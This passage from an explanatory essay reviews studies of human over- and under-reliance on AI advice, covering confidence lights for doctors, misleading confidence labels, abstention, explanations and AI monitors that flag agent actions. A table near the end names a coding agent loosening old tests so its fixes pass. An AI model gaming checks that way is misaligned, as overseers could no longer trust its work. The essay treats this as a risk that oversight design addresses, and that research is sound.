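On the sound recommendations, their odds of a right answer were 18% lower. That difference could be chance, but the interval runs from 40% lower odds to 13% higher, so the experiment doesn't rule out a real loss from judging first. A small loss on good advice could matter a lot with a reliable agent. Suppose an agent is right 95 times in 100, and reviewers who see its answer first handle 80% of the sound outputs and 50% of the faulty ones correctly. Going by the two odds ratios, judging first would prevent about 0.8 mistakes on faulty outputs per 100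 and add about 3 on sound ones. Judging first would then be worthwhile only if a missed fault did more than four times as much harm as a needless rejection.

So judging first reduced over-reliance, but its effect on under-reliance is unclear. The experiment didn't test whether the teachers kept the habit afterwards, though they could have, since judging first doesn't require special software. Before an engineer sees the agent's fix, she can write down how much an annual customer should get back, even though she can't write a whole fix herself. The review page could hide the agent's summary until she has entered that figure.

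### A traffic light for doctors

An interface can point out the cases that most need checking instead of slowing people down on every case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 doctors who had been trained in AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. A control group saw only the recommendations. The other doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical questions and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured light.

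According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the researchers planned to have three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rate their confidence in the recommendation, and to set the light's colour from the average. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, an average of 85% would give a red light and an average of 95% an orange one.

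Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. Both groups had taken AI training, so this is good evidence that changing the interface can improve on training alone. But the doctors saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

The 7.6 points are also an average over flawed and sound recommendations. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it would be about 15 points on each. The average doesn't show whether the doctors also made better use of the sound recommendations. The trial also didn't retest the doctors without the cues. There is little reason to expect the benefit to last once the cues are removed, because a red light gives a doctor information about one patient and doesn't teach her to spot the next error.

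The researchers wrote the errors themselves, which may have made the light more accurate than it would be in a hospital. GPT-5.1 may easily detect a mistake that somebody else inserted into its advice. It is less likely to detect its own mistakes, and the other two models may make the same ones. The light could then be orange or green on the recommendations that doctors most need to question.

A light that misses many faults can be worse than no light. Suppose 5 of an agent's 100 fixes are faulty, and an engineer who reviews them all with moderate care catches 65% of the faults, or about 3. With a light, she checks the fixes it marks red closely and finds every fault among them, but she only skims the rest and finds none. She then catches 4 faults if the light marks 4 of the 5, but only 2 if it marks 2. Either way, the light saves her a lot of time, so she may well think it is working.

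### When the label is wrong

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of misleading confidence labels. They had 184 people solve 20 difficult logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Each piece of advice was labelled high, medium or low confidence. The label was helpful on eight puzzles, where right advice was marked high or wrong advice low. It was misleading on seven, where wrong advice was marked high or right advice low. On the other five, the label was medium.

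With helpful labels, people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. With misleading labels, it rose by 2.

Misleading labels made people more likely both to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one and to keep a wrong answer when the AI was right. The ratio of times people made the first mistake to times they avoided it rose from 0.14 to 0.46. For the second mistake, the ratio was 0.54 with helpful labels and 6.29 with misleading ones, so people with misleading labels kept a wrong answer about six times as often as they switched to the AI's right one.

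Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed something was wrong with the misleading labels, because they rated that advice as slightly less useful. A simpler explanation for the mistakes is that people followed advice labeled high confidence and ignored advice labeled low confidence, as someone who believed every label would.

Everyone saw the puzzles in the same order, and the helpful and misleading labels appeared on different puzzles, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. Still, a gap this large suggests that a company should check a confidence label against known answers before showing it to operators. The experiment didn't test people after taking the labels away. Li and Steyvers's participants learned to correct for an AI's misleading confidence, but they saw the right answer after every judgement.

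### Room to say "I don't know"

An engineer who can't tell whether a fix is right can say so and ask a colleague instead of accepting or rejecting it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that people rarely take this option once an AI has offered an answer.

In five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI in the experiments almost always got wrong. In the first two experiments, "I don't know" and similar responses fell from 36% to 6% and from 44% to 3% when people could ask the AI. In the other three, some participants won 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table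 shows how often people declined:

| Experiment | No AI, no payment | No AI, payment | AI, no payment | AI, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment explained once | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Payment repeated with every question | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Same, with the AI's answer always on screen | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |

Without payment, people with AI got 9% of the questions right, compared with 28% for people without it, so some people with AI must have given up answers they would have got right on their own. Yet people with AI had an average confidence of 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without it.

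Payment helped a little. People with AI asked it less often and got more answers right, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. In the last experiment, the published averages imply that people with AI lost about 6.5 cents per question, while people without it lost less than 1 cent.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the AI was almost always wrong. But participants had little way of knowing that, and someone who expects an AI to be right most of the time has good reason to answer. The researchers acknowledge that people might react differently to an AI that is usually right.

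The experiments could detect only over-reliance, since ignoring the AI almost never made anyone miss a right answer. They also didn't test whether paid participants stayed more careful once the payments stopped. The size of the effect is still a reason to put a "can't tell" button beside "accept" and "reject", and to make sure that nobody is penalized for pressing it. It is an open question whether teaching people how language models fail would also make them willing to say "I don't know" again.

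### Explanations and selective automation

Agents usually explain their work, and companies often respond to bad decisions by asking for more explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps. Its first version, *The Persuasion Paradox* (April 2026), argued that fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant on AI without making them more accurate.

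The August revision claims more narrowly that the best kind of help depends on the task. On visual puzzles about patterns of shapes, people were no more accurate with the AI's explanations than with its answer alone. On logic problems from the US law-school admission test, the AI's explanations worked better than any other kind of help. People got 55.5% right with explanations written by experts and 47% with the AI's probabilities. Only those who saw the AI's explanations beat the 60% the AI scored alone. The narrower claim fits these results better, since explanations clearly did more than persuade people on the logic problems.

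The AI's explanations also reduced over-reliance on the logic problems by helping people recover from its wrong answers. People still accepted many wrong answers, whatever kind of help they got. The paper does not report testing whether people reasoned better afterwards without the explanations.

Whether an explanation helps may depend on how easy it is to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A summary that states "annual customer, cancelled in month six, refund $60, clause 4 of the contract" is quicker to check than a paragraph about how carefully the agent considered refunds.

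More information can also improve results without improving people's judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people handled 61.8% of an AI's advice correctly when they saw only its overall recommendation, and 66.9% when they also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of data. They were no better at telling good advice from bad. Their results improved because they followed the AI more often and it was right 75% of the time, but they also followed more of its bad advice.

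Another option is selective automation, in which the system accepts the AI's most confident answers automatically and sends the rest to a person. Cohen and colleagues calculated that this would have given the highest accuracy on the visual puzzles. They couldn't assess it on the logic problems, because the AI was usually very confident whether it was right or wrong. A billing agent that is confident in every summary would cause the same problem.

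A second AI system could choose the cases instead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2025 study by Kale and colleagues in which people reviewed only the actions that an AI monitor had flagged. This raised the detection rate by about 15% with false alarms held at 1%. These reviewers could not catch what the monitor missed, so somebody would still have to check a sample of the actions it did not flag.

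### Help for both errors

The most direct attempt to reduce both errors is Srinivasan and Thomason's *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which adjusted the help people received according to how much they trusted the AI at that moment. Doctors diagnosed patients and laypeople answered science questions. For each problem, they decided alone, saw the AI's advice, decided again, learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI.

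When the AI's help was left unchanged, doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then had the AI give reasons for its answer when people's trust in it was low, and reasons it might be wrong when their trust was high. Supporting reasons reduced under-reliance, and opposing reasons reduced over-reliance. Together, the two methods cut both kinds of mistake by up to 38%. Forced pauses reduced only over-reliance.

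That 38% is the best result from several small experiments, with about 20 doctors or 30 laypeople in each condition. Srinivasan and Thomason also couldn't infer trust accurately enough from behaviour, so their method needs people to report it after every decision, which an engineer might soon tire of doing.

An AI that sometimes declines to answer may reduce under-reliance. According to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experts who got advice on every question accepted less and less of it, while occasional abstentions largely prevented this decline. But the AI's advice in these tasks was always acceptable, so the experiment couldn't show whether abstentions would also lead experts to accept more bad advice.

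Some effects of working with AI last after people stop using it, but they aren't always good. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people who had worked with a very confident AI stayed more confident in themselves afterwards. Feedback reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

### What to train and what to redesign

No published experiment appears to have randomly given some operators training, some a redesigned task, some both and some neither. The doctors' traffic-light trial comes closest, but it had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the light would have worked as well without the course. Deciding which problems call for training is therefore partly a matter of reasoning about their causes:

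| Problem | Remedy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent loosens old tests | Redesign: lock them | The engineer no longer has to judge the agent's intent on this point |
| The engineer skips checks when she is busy | Redesign: ask for the expected refund first, or give her fewer fixes | She already knows that she should check |
| She never learns that a fix she rejected was good | Redesign: have a colleague check a sample of rejections | A course can't supply outcomes that nobody records |
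| She can't think of a test that would expose the fault | Training | A reminder to test doesn't tell her what to test |
| She mistakes a slip for a goal the agent is pursuing | Training, with reruns | She has to know which evidence separates the two |
| She believes a confidence label too much or too little | Both | The company has to check the label, and she needs practice with feedback |
| A new agent fails on different kinds of fix | Both | The company has to find the new weak spots, and she has to learn to check them |

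Redesign should take priority when it can remove a judgement entirely, as locking the tests does. If it only adds a signal, such as a coloured light, the engineer still needs training, because she has to judge the light as well as the agent.

A company that installs such a light could turn it off for one in 20 fixes, chosen at random and including some with planted faults. If the engineer catches far fewer faults without the light, she depends on it, and the company will know to add checks before the light fails or a new agent makes it unreliable.
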